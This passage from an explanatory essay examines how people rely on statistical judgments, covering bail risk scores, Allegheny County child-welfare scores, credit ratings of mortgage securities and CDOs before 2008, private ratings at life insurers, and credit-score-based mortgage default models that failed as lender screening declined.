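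*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people forgave a person's forecasting errors more easily than a statistical model's. Volunteers could earn money by betting on either a model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

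In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the opposite. People estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise their answers after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They had not seen the algorithm fail, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

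A bail judge sees a misleading sample of mistakes, because the local news may report an attack by a low-scoring defendant she released, but nobody will know if she jails a high-scoring defendant who would have been harmless. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra detentions did not detectably improve the misconduct rate. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, a missed fault corrected itself without any signal, and people went on trusting the program.

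### Standing and blame

Professional standing makes it easier to reject advice. A judge's job is to exercise judgment, and under *Loomis* judges are not supposed to let a score decide a case. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, argues that scores which misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. That gives a judge reason not to rely on a score that looks wrong. But her standing doesn't make the override correct. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

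Fear of blame can push judges towards a score or away from it. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. But when Virginia introduced scores for sex offenders, sentences fell overall, even though the rules allowed longer sentences for high scorers and no reductions for anyone else. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected lenient judges from political blame, though they could not test this directly.

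Albright compared cases in which Kentucky bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame if a release went badly. This effect is much larger than the small change in Kentucky's overall release rate might suggest, but it applies only to borderline cases.

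Judges are more likely to be blamed for their decisions during elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges had learned nothing new about the score's accuracy, so campaign pressure seems to have caused their extra deference.

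### Information that the score leaves out

Call centre staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that uses county records to rate each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the tool to use wrong values for some inputs and show staff wrong scores, which created an unplanned test of whether officials can recognize such errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and reported the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

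The staff responded to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They could look up much of the same family history themselves and had heard the caller's account, so a score that didn't fit the facts could stand out. The subpostmasters' judges had no comparable records to check against Horizon. The result is encouraging, but it concerns errors in inputs that staff could see. It doesn't show that they would notice if the tool had weighed correct inputs badly.

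Discretion to correct a score also allows prejudice to affect decisions. In three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, people made hypothetical decisions about teachers using predictions of the teachers' performance. Participants didn't follow an algorithm any more readily than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

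The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found a pattern that resembles selective adherence in real sentencing decisions. Racial disparities grew in the courts where risk scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more willing to be lenient despite a high score if the defendant was white.

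## Triple-A credit ratings on mortgage securities before 2008

The banks, insurers and pension funds that bought mortgage securities before 2008 had less freedom to disregard credit ratings than a bail judge has to disregard a risk score. Regulations and their own investment policies often required them to buy securities with particular ratings. Ratings were used this way because they had a good record on corporate debt. The agencies then applied the same letter grades to mortgage securities, which were very different from corporate debt.

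### What a rating measures

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt on time. Moody's, which grew out of a 1909 manual on railroad bonds, uses a scale of 21 steps, called notches, from Aaa down to C. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use similar letters, with AAA, or "triple-A", at the top. The top ten notches count as "investment grade", and bonds below them are called "high yield" or "junk".

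In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010), Moody's chief executive and one of his senior managers, told the US Senate that ratings express relative risk, so an Aaa bond should lose less than an Aa bond. That is a claim about ranking, not calibration. But Moody's also published default studies, which let investors attach default rates to each rating. Aaa ratings of companies had a very strong record between 1970 and 2006. No company defaulted within a year of holding one, about one in 1,000 defaulted within five years, and about one in 200 defaulted within ten.

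### How an opinion became a requirement

American regulators began to rely on the agencies' ratings during the Depression. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency let the national banks it supervised ignore falling market prices on bonds with high enough ratings. In 1936 the Comptroller barred them from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further in 1975, when it tied the capital that stockbrokers must hold to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified at once, and few others joined them for decades.

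Other rules followed for money market funds, pension funds and insurers. From 2002, a US bank that held $100 of ordinary home loans needed $4 of capital to cover possible losses. If it swapped the loans for mortgage securities rated AAA or AA, it needed only $1.60, so the rating saved the bank money whether or not anyone there believed it.

Ratings-based rules also created demand for a new kind of product. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, give the example of an investor who isn't allowed to buy a company loan rated B, well below investment grade, but can buy a AAA security made from a pool of B-rated loans, which would pay more interest than an ordinary AAA corporate bond. They add that regulation can't explain the demand for AAA in particular, since money market funds could also buy AA. Investors may have treated AAA as the only grade that meant "no risk". Bankers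 met the demand by labelling 70–85% of a typical deal AAA.

### Making triple-A securities from weaker loans

Suppose a bank pools 100 home loans of $1 each. Every loan has a 10% chance of defaulting, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The bank sells claims on the pool in slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. The bottom slice takes the first $15 of losses, the middle slice takes the next $10, and the senior slice loses money only if more than 25 loans default.

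If the loans default independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that more than 25 fail is about one in 240,000. The senior slice is then far safer than any single loan in it, without any fraud.

Now suppose that one time in twenty a national housing slump raises every loan's chance of default to 30%, and that it is about 9% otherwise. The average is still 10%, so a record of individual loans would look the same. But about 30 loans fail in a slump, so the overall chance that the senior slice loses something rises to about one in 24. That is 10,000 times higher than before, although only the correlation between the loans has changed.

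Bankers also used the middle slices of mortgage pools to make many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities created by pooling debts and slicing the pool. In the example, a bank could collect the middle slices of 100 pools and call the top 75% of that collection senior. If defaults were independent, the senior part would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a loss, but in a national slump nearly all the middle slices would fail together.

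| Slice | Average loss in the slump |
|---|---|
| Bottom slice of a mortgage pool | almost 100% |
| Middle slice | 97% |
| Senior slice | 7% |
| Senior slice of a CDO made from middle slices | 96% |

Two senior slices might both have carried a AAA rating, even though an error in estimating the correlation between mortgage defaults would cost the holder of one a little and ruin the holder of the other.

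The agencies knew that correlation between defaults mattered, but they had little to measure it with. In *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010), Witt recalls that when he joined Moody's in 2000, its model for CDOs of this kind assumed independent defaults, though it made some allowance for similar assets by treating the pool as if it held fewer assets. Moody's published a model with correlated defaults in 2004 and revised its correlation assumptions in 2005. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about default correlations even for the same typical CDO. Investors would not have guessed from two AAA ratings on a security that the agencies disagreed about a number on which both ratings depended.

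### A record from another kind of bond

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States held that rating. By 2007, therefore, almost everything with the top rating was unlike the companies that had given the rating its good reputation. Analysts rate a company mainly by studying its accounts, managers and industry, but they rate a mortgage security by estimating how many borrowers will default and working out how cash from thousands of loans will flow through the deal. This was a distribution shift, but investors saw the same rating as before. The models used to estimate defaults were also failing.

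The new securities had a good record of their own. McDaniel and Yoshizawa testified that before the crisis, investment-grade securities of this type had slightly lower losses than investment-grade corporate bonds, which led many investors to think them safer. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that in 2006 Moody's downgraded only 1.2% of the 71,462 tranches that had a Moody's rating at the start of the year.

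That record was much thinner than the number of tranches suggests. Bankers had issued most of them recently, as yearly output rose from 9,353 tranches in 2000 to 47,055 in 2006. None had existed during a steep national fall in house prices. The 3/n rule for clean records assumes independent cases, but thousands of securities that depend on one housing market are closer to a single case when the risk is a fall in that market. CDOs concentrated the risk further. In a sample of 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that home loans backed most of the assets, and that about three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

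McDaniel and Yoshizawa say that Moody's began warning about looser lending standards in 2003 and demanded more protection for its top rating. By 2006, an Aaa security backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) would have lost money only if more than half of the mortgages in the pool defaulted and lenders recovered only half of each home's appraised value. But Witt explains that it was hard to go beyond the data, because analysts who wanted a stricter method needed objective evidence, which nearly always came from the past.

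### How the ratings failed

In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had carried its top rating. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008, so many securities fell from investment grade to junk in one step. According to the Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006.

CDOs did worst. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reports that S&P gave AAA CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. *Structured Credit Ratings*, by the consultancy Fideres, puts the ratio at 5,000 for AAA CDOs of asset-backed securities from 2006. The ratios differ so much partly because they depend on which CDOs are counted, and partly because the predicted rates are so low that a small change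 in them changes the ratio greatly.

Bad models were only part of the problem with AAA ratings. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one major agency's working data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. It compares the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that its analysts did rate AAA. The analysts' share was larger in 84% of deals, and across the whole sample it was larger by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The analysts raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4% where the model's figure was lowest, but added nothing where it was already about 85%.

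Griffin and Tang could not explain the analysts' adjustments to the model's results by factors the model might have left out, such as the CDO manager's experience, insurance or other protections for investors. Deals with larger upward adjustments later had more downgrades, so the model, though flawed, was a better predictor than the adjusted results. The agency had also relaxed its standard for how often a AAA security may default. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the original standard, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had kept to both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight notches lower.

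### The evidence that most triple-A mortgage securities held up

AAA-rated mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3% of their value on average by the end of 2013, and those backed by subprime loans did better than the rest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) report these results in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, which tests the common claim that worthless mortgage securities with false ratings brought down the financial system. They tracked what the securities paid. Their full dataset covers some 143,000 securities, nearly all without a government guarantee.

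An investor who bought AAA mortgage securities at face value would have earned roughly 2.4–3.3% a year, compared with 3–4% on ten-year government bonds in 2008. Losses on mortgage securities of all ratings came to less than $350 billion, under 2.5% of a year's US output. Ospina and Uhlig doubt that losses of that size can explain a worldwide recession.

This is strong evidence that the ratings were not worthless, and it fits the example, in which the first senior slice loses only 7% in a slump. A severe downgrade also doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, since a security can drop from AAA to junk because its holders will probably lose two cents in the dollar.

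It does not justify the ratings, though. If one AAA company in 200 defaults within ten years and its lenders recover half their money, lenders to AAA companies lose 0.25% on average. The mortgage securities lost about nine times as much, mostly in less time. Ospina and Uhlig themselves say that the losses were "magnitudes larger" than a AAA rating should allow. The Federal Reserve also helped borrowers by cutting interest rates almost to zero, and the government subsidized changes to many loans. Without that help, the losses would probably have been higher.

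Ospina and Uhlig also leave out CDOs, which they accept lost heavily and had much less accurate ratings. Those losses were borne by institutions that the rest of the financial system depended on. By late 2008, banks and insurers had written down $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities. Citigroup wrote down $34 billion on these CDOs, and the insurer AIG wrote down $33 billion. The rating agencies were therefore modestly wrong about mortgage-backed securities and disastrously wrong about the CDOs built from them, and the AAA label did not help buyers distinguish between the two.

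### Who paid, who chose and who knew

The bank that issues a security pays for its rating, and critics blame this arrangement for the failure. Witt, who managed part of Moody's CDO group until 2005, says Goldman Sachs asked him to keep Rick Michalek, an exceptionally thorough lawyer, off its deals for a year. Michalek had already been reprimanded over complaints from banks, and Witt complied because he feared that a call to his superiors would get Michalek fired. Witt also recalls that S&P was slow to update its interest-rate assumptions when rates rose in 2004, so it rated some mortgage securities higher than Moody's did, and Moody's lost business.

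He also recalled in his testimony that when Moody's tightened its ratings of securities backed by commercial property early in the crisis, its market share fell from 75% to 25%. Moody's was willing to lose the business, but the size of the loss shows how much business issuers could take away from a strict agency. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined more than two million emails and found little evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing ones. But this pressure can affect ratings without analysts taking orders, because an agency can drift towards leniency if only its lenient decisions bring in work.

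Issuers could also ask several agencies for a view and hire the most generous, a practice called ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, especially if that rating came from S&P, but over 80% of tranches had two or three ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone would not produce that result, but it would fit what they call catering, in which each agency relaxes its standards to match the other. If so, investors who took comfort from a second rating were relying on a check that was not independent, as the FBI did when its second examiner knew the first one's answer.

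The agencies made matters worse by publishing their methods. Bankers could run the agencies' software before asking for a rating and adjust a deal until it just passed. Witt defends publication because it exposes favouritism and lets outsiders catch mistakes, but he accepts that issuers will build their deals to fit a known method. A company can't easily redesign itself to suit a rating model, so the agencies' record in rating companies contained little of this kind of selection.

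Another explanation is that many buyers were never fooled by the ratings. AAA CDO tranches paid more interest than AAA corporate bonds, which suggests that investors saw more risk in them. Ospina and Uhlig cite research by Sergey Chernenko and others on the holdings of insurers and mutual funds, which found that some investors understood that AAA securities could carry different risks. A fund manager required to buy AAA securities could earn extra income from a risky one and point to its rating if it lost money. On this account, the people who set such requirements over-trusted the ratings, and buyers took advantage of that trust.

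The write-downs suggest that this wasn't true of everyone. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch helped to create CDOs and still kept tens of billions of dollars of them, which they would probably not have done if the whole firm had expected a collapse. Individual traders may have known better and collected their bonuses anyway. Witt adds that most investors hardly distinguished between the well-known agencies, which is how people behave when they want a label and care little about the opinion behind it. Some buyers probably trusted the ratings and others only wanted the label, but a rule that accepts any AAA rating treats both the same.

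### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness, and they largely did. Banks must now judge for themselves whether a borrower can pay. The capital they hold against a slice of a securitization is set by a formula based on the share of the underlying loans in arrears and the slice's position in the order of losses. The SEC finished removing ratings from its main rule on money market funds in 2015.

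Another part of the act exposed agencies to lawsuits if issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Investors were supposedly free to ignore the ratings, but SEC rules still required them in the documents for public asset-backed deals, so new issues stalled until the SEC agreed not to enforce the requirement.

The act did not change who issues ratings. Fideres reports that Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issue over 95% of all ratings, and issuers still pay for most of them. The act also left out insurers, which individual states regulate. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), written by three NAIC staff members, explains that state regulators "can and do" still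 use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs. An agency only has to be on the SEC's list of recognized agencies and apply to the NAIC, so the regulators rely on it "with no oversight".

### Private ratings at life insurers

Life insurers have recently bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans and bonds that don't trade on public markets. Much of it carries a private letter rating, which only the issuer and a few investors can see. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago report that life insurers' holdings with such ratings grew tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025. In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners proposed replacing its six risk categories with twenty, which would raise some insurers' capital requirements more than others'. The insurers facing the larger increases turned most to private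 ratings.

Among investment-grade bonds bought between 2020 and 2024, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of those with public ratings. After adjusting for other differences between the bonds, Drexler and Polacek estimate that investment-grade private ratings are about three notches too high. They found no such gap below investment grade. The whole sample contains only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, so the estimates are rough.

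Buyers seem to have known about the extra risk. Bonds with private ratings paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar bonds with public ones, partly to compensate for default risk and partly because they are hard to sell. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for that extra interest, whether a rating was private added almost nothing to their ability to predict default. They conclude that the inflated ratings distort capital requirements much more than they mislead investors. This is the clearest evidence yet that buyers understood the risk, though it comes from a different market and from years without a major credit crisis.

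In 2010, McDaniel and Yoshizawa of Moody's told the Senate that charging investors would only move the conflict of interest, because investors also gain from high ratings on what they own. Drexler and Polacek's account supports this argument. They write that investors pay for private ratings and that the capital rules give them a reason to want high ones.

Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that private ratings "systematically understate credit risk" and that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year as a result, Institutional Investor reported in 2026. KBRA, a rating agency with a stake in the business, challenged their methods in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give generous ratings, according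 to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025).

The NAIC had directly compared its own staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were about three notches higher on average, as The Royal Gazette reports. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the gap as 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. In 17 cases, a security that NAIC staff had rated as junk received an investment-grade private rating. The industry objected, and the NAIC withdrew its report on the comparison in 2025.

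Regulators have since gained the power to challenge individual ratings, a change that Sonnichsen and colleagues describe as a move from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance". NAIC staff analyse a suspect security themselves, and regulators can reject its rating if the two assessments differ by at least three notches. The power took effect on 1 January 2026, but the necessary systems were still unfinished, according to Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026). The systems were working by August, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

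That gives regulators the kind of independent check that CDO buyers lacked. But the threshold is about as large as Drexler and Polacek's estimate of average ratings inflation, so regulators could not overturn many of the inflated ratings. The NAIC expects to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances", and even if every bond an insurer owned were rated two notches too high, none would meet the threshold.

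## Credit scores and the mortgage default models that stopped working

To rate a pool of mortgages, an agency had to estimate how many borrowers would default, and its models relied heavily on their credit scores. But as lenders and investors came to depend on those scores, borrowers with a given score became riskier, and models fitted to earlier loans predicted far too few defaults.

### What a credit score leaves out

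The best-known American credit score comes from FICO, formerly Fair Isaac. It ranks people by how likely they are to have trouble with a debt in the next two years, which could mean anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk. FICO calculates the score from a person's borrowing history, such as the types of credit they use and how much they owe, and leaves out their income and assets.

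A credit score only ranks borrowers, so a lender or rating agency that wants a probability of default has to fit a statistical model to past loans. These models also use the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The score and the ratio are both hard information, meaning facts about a borrower that other people can verify. Soft information is what only the lender on the spot can learn, for example that an applicant's job looks insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

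In the mid-1990s, credit scores became central to mortgage lending through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home loans. *Formulaic Transparency* (Bhidé, 2017) describes how the two companies replaced thick books of guidelines with software that relied on FICO scores, although FICO had designed the scores for consumer credit rather than mortgages. Fannie Mae wanted to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and shorten the process from more than eight weeks to five days.

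Fair-lending rules also encouraged lenders to follow the score. Bank examiners look more closely at lenders that let staff override it, because staff could use overrides to discriminate. According to Bhidé, large American banks with nationwide branches therefore allowed their local staff no overrides, whereas every European bank he surveyed allowed some. Loan officers at these American banks had much less freedom than bail judges to act on something the score had missed.

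### How reliance changed the borrowers behind a score

Suppose 100 people with the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio apply for mortgages, and 20 of them would default. Each default costs whoever holds the loan $50,000. A loan officer can identify 15 of the 20 by interviewing all the applicants, at $500 each. A lender that keeps its loans spends $50,000 on interviews and avoids $750,000 in losses. It makes 85 loans, of which five default, so a statistician who studies its records will conclude that people with this score default about 6% of the time.

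Now suppose the lender sells all its loans to investors. They can check the score, but not what the loan officer learned or whether an interview took place, so they pay the same price for every loan with that score. The interviews still cost $50,000 but save the lender nothing, and every rejected applicant is a lost sale. The lender stops interviewing and makes all 100 loans, of which 20% default. FICO hasn't changed its formula and the applicants are the same people, so a model fitted to the old records still predicts 6%.

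If the lender sells only some of its loans, and can't choose which, the interviews are worthwhile as long as the savings on the loans it keeps cover their cost. In this example, they pay for themselves until the lender sells about 93% of its loans, or somewhat fewer if it also counts the profit on lost sales. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, prove that such thresholds exist in a more general model. They expect different lenders to reach the threshold at different times, so screening across the market would decline gradually.

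In the paper's model, investors realize that lenders have stopped screening, and they pay less for the loans. Screening still doesn't return, because a lender that did screen couldn't prove it and so couldn't sell its loans for more. Only people who keep using the old statistical model misjudge the loans.

Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship found in past data can break down when a new policy changes people's incentives. In a standard example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs would disappear.

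In the mortgage market, lenders' incentives changed because investors bought loans based on hard information such as credit scores. Relying on the score made it a worse predictor of default, the reverse of a self-fulfilling prediction. Rajan and colleagues point out that using a longer history of loans would probably make the model worse, since it would mix loans from lenders who screened borrowers with loans from lenders who didn't.

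### What happened to subprime loans

Rajan and colleagues tested this account on subprime home-purchase loans that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and later sold into securities. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold this way rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

"The Failure of Models That Predict Failure" found that the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and almost 50% in 2006. Two borrowers who looked the same on these measures might have paid very different rates in 1997, but by 2006 their rates were usually much closer. The spread of interest rates shrank fastest among borrowers with scores below 600, for whom soft information should matter most.

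The weak link in 1997 doesn't prove that lenders were using soft information well, because some of the variation could have been haphazard pricing. The published version of the research, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), helps to answer this doubt. It reports that interest rates predicted default less well as lenders sold more of their loans, so earlier rates must have contained information about borrowers that later rates lacked. The article covers the same years as the 2009 draft and keeps its main finding, but the detailed figures here come from the draft.

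For their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and the borrower's paperwork to estimate each loan's chance of default within two years. The researchers then used it to predict defaults on later loans. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error they report.

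| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model missed more than half of the defaults on 2004 loans and more than three-quarters of those on 2006 loans. By its measures, borrowers were getting safer. Their average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006, and the model predicted a lower default rate for 2006 loans than for 2001 loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, as the theory predicts.

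Falling interest rates may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The model treats a low interest rate as a sign of a safe borrower, but rates fell across the economy after 2000, so it may have rated borrowers as safer just because credit was cheaper. Refitting the model every year on all earlier loans should reduce this problem, and doing so cut the gap to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 points for 2006 loans.

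### Two checks on the explanation

Some borrowers gave lenders full documentation of their income and assets, and others gave little or none. If the errors came from lost soft information, they should be larger for the second group, because the lender had more to find out. Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models for the two groups and refitted them each year.

| Year of loan | Gap with full documentation | Gap with low documentation |
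|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 2002 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 2003 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 2004 | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 2005 | 5.9 points | 10.6 points |
| 2006 | 9.8 points | 20.1 points |

Both kinds of loan were concentrated in mostly the same postal areas, so differences in local house prices or unemployment are unlikely to explain the contrast. But the contrast did not appear until 2003, so lost soft information is a less convincing explanation for the errors in 2001 and 2002. Borrowers with few documents may also have been more vulnerable when the economy weakened.

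The second check was a placebo test, which applied the same method to years when lenders' incentives had hardly changed. A model fitted to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 underpredicted defaults on 1999 loans by 0.9 percentage points. Another, fitted to loans from 1997 to 1999, was off by 1.0 point for 2000 loans. Neither error differed significantly from zero. The errors were this small even though a recession began in 2001, within two years of the later loans. The test shows that the method doesn't automatically produce large errors, although it covers only two years.

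### House prices and other explanations

Falling house prices, the most obvious rival explanation, cannot explain the errors on loans from 2004 or before, because national prices didn't fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. Prices affect defaults because a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house and repay the loan if the price has risen, but may have to default if the house is worth less than the debt.

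For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in house prices in each borrower's state over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The gap fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, leaving about 59% and 40% of the error, respectively. This adjustment may not remove the whole effect of house prices, because the model was fitted mainly to data from a period of rising prices, which contained little evidence of how borrowers behave in a steep fall, and because state averages hide worse falls in particular towns.

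They also considered whether selling loans had made it cheaper for lenders to raise money, so that they could afford to take on riskier customers. Lenders should then have charged those customers more, which would have widened the spread of interest rates at each score, but the spread narrowed. Borrowers might also have found ways to inflate their scores. Inflated scores should drop soon after the loan, especially among borrowers with low scores, but in a separate set of loans such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores.

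### The cutoff at 620

Researchers can also use the credit score cutoff of 620 to study how reliance on scores affected screening. In the 1990s, Freddie Mac told lenders to regard a score below 620 as a "strong indication that the borrower's credit reputation is ...". The cutoff spread through the industry, although borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, using more than a million securitized subprime loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, there were about twice as many just above 620 as just below it. Those just above should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was about half a percentage point to one point higher, when the average was 5%. Keys and colleagues concluded that investors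 preferred loans above 620, so lenders knew they could sell them easily and checked the borrowers less carefully.

Their results for full-documentation loans support this explanation. These loans had a similar cutoff at 600, again with about twice as many loans just above it as just below, but default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. Less screening apparently did little harm when the paperwork already covered the borrower's income and assets.

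Bubb and Kaufman argue instead, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, that lenders adopted the cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told them to examine applicants below 620 more carefully, and because underwriting software then included the rule. Close review costs money, so it makes sense to reserve it for riskier applicants. On this view, loans just above 620 would default more often than loans just below it even if the lender planned to keep them.

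The two accounts make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sell. Keys and colleagues had mainly used data on loans already sold, which can't show whether lenders were more likely to sell a loan just above 620 than one just below. Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans that lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not.

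Keys and his co-authors replied that this analysis wrongly combined the market for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy with the market for loans that only private firms would securitize. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The cutoff still affected screening in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

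Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about the cutoff, so it is poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. But on either account, lenders looked less closely at borrowers with passing scores, and borrowers just above the cutoff then defaulted more often than those just below it. Lenders may have been right to save money on closer checks, but the cutoff still made the score a worse guide to risk near 620, because borrowers below it had passed a stricter check.

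### Models that failed without private securitization

*Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper, presents the main objection to Rajan and colleagues' explanation. It examines millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. Private firms had almost stopped turning mortgages into securities by about 2008, yet models fitted to one period could still be very inaccurate in another, whether they used logistic regression, the traditional method, or machine learning.

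Kiefer and Mayock propose that the models fail because the same facts about a borrower imply different risks of default in different economic conditions. A small down payment, for example, is less risky when house prices are about to rise than when they are about to fall. A model fitted during a boom reflects how such borrowers perform in a boom. This would make default models unstable even if every lender screened as carefully as before.

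The two explanations call for different remedies. When Kiefer and Mayock fitted models to loans from both good and bad economic conditions, logistic regression generally became more stable, but a random forest, a machine-learning method, improved little. Old data can help when economic conditions recur, but they make new loans look safer than they are if lenders have stopped doing something that made the old loans safer.

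Their evidence shows that the growth of private securitization can't be the only reason default models fail, but it doesn't rule out that lenders' incentives had an effect before 2008. Lenders also didn't go back to bearing the risk themselves when private securitization ended. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee most new American mortgages, as Bhidé notes, so a lender may still gain little by learning more about a borrower than the two companies require.

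Bhidé also questions whether selling loans led lenders to stop gathering soft information, as Rajan and colleagues describe. He argues that American lenders could sell so many loans because rules had already pushed them to rely on scores instead of soft information. If lenders know little more about borrowers than investors do, investors have less reason to fear that they are buying the worst loans. Both accounts could be true, with loan sales and the loss of soft information reinforcing each other.

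### How much of the error came from reliance

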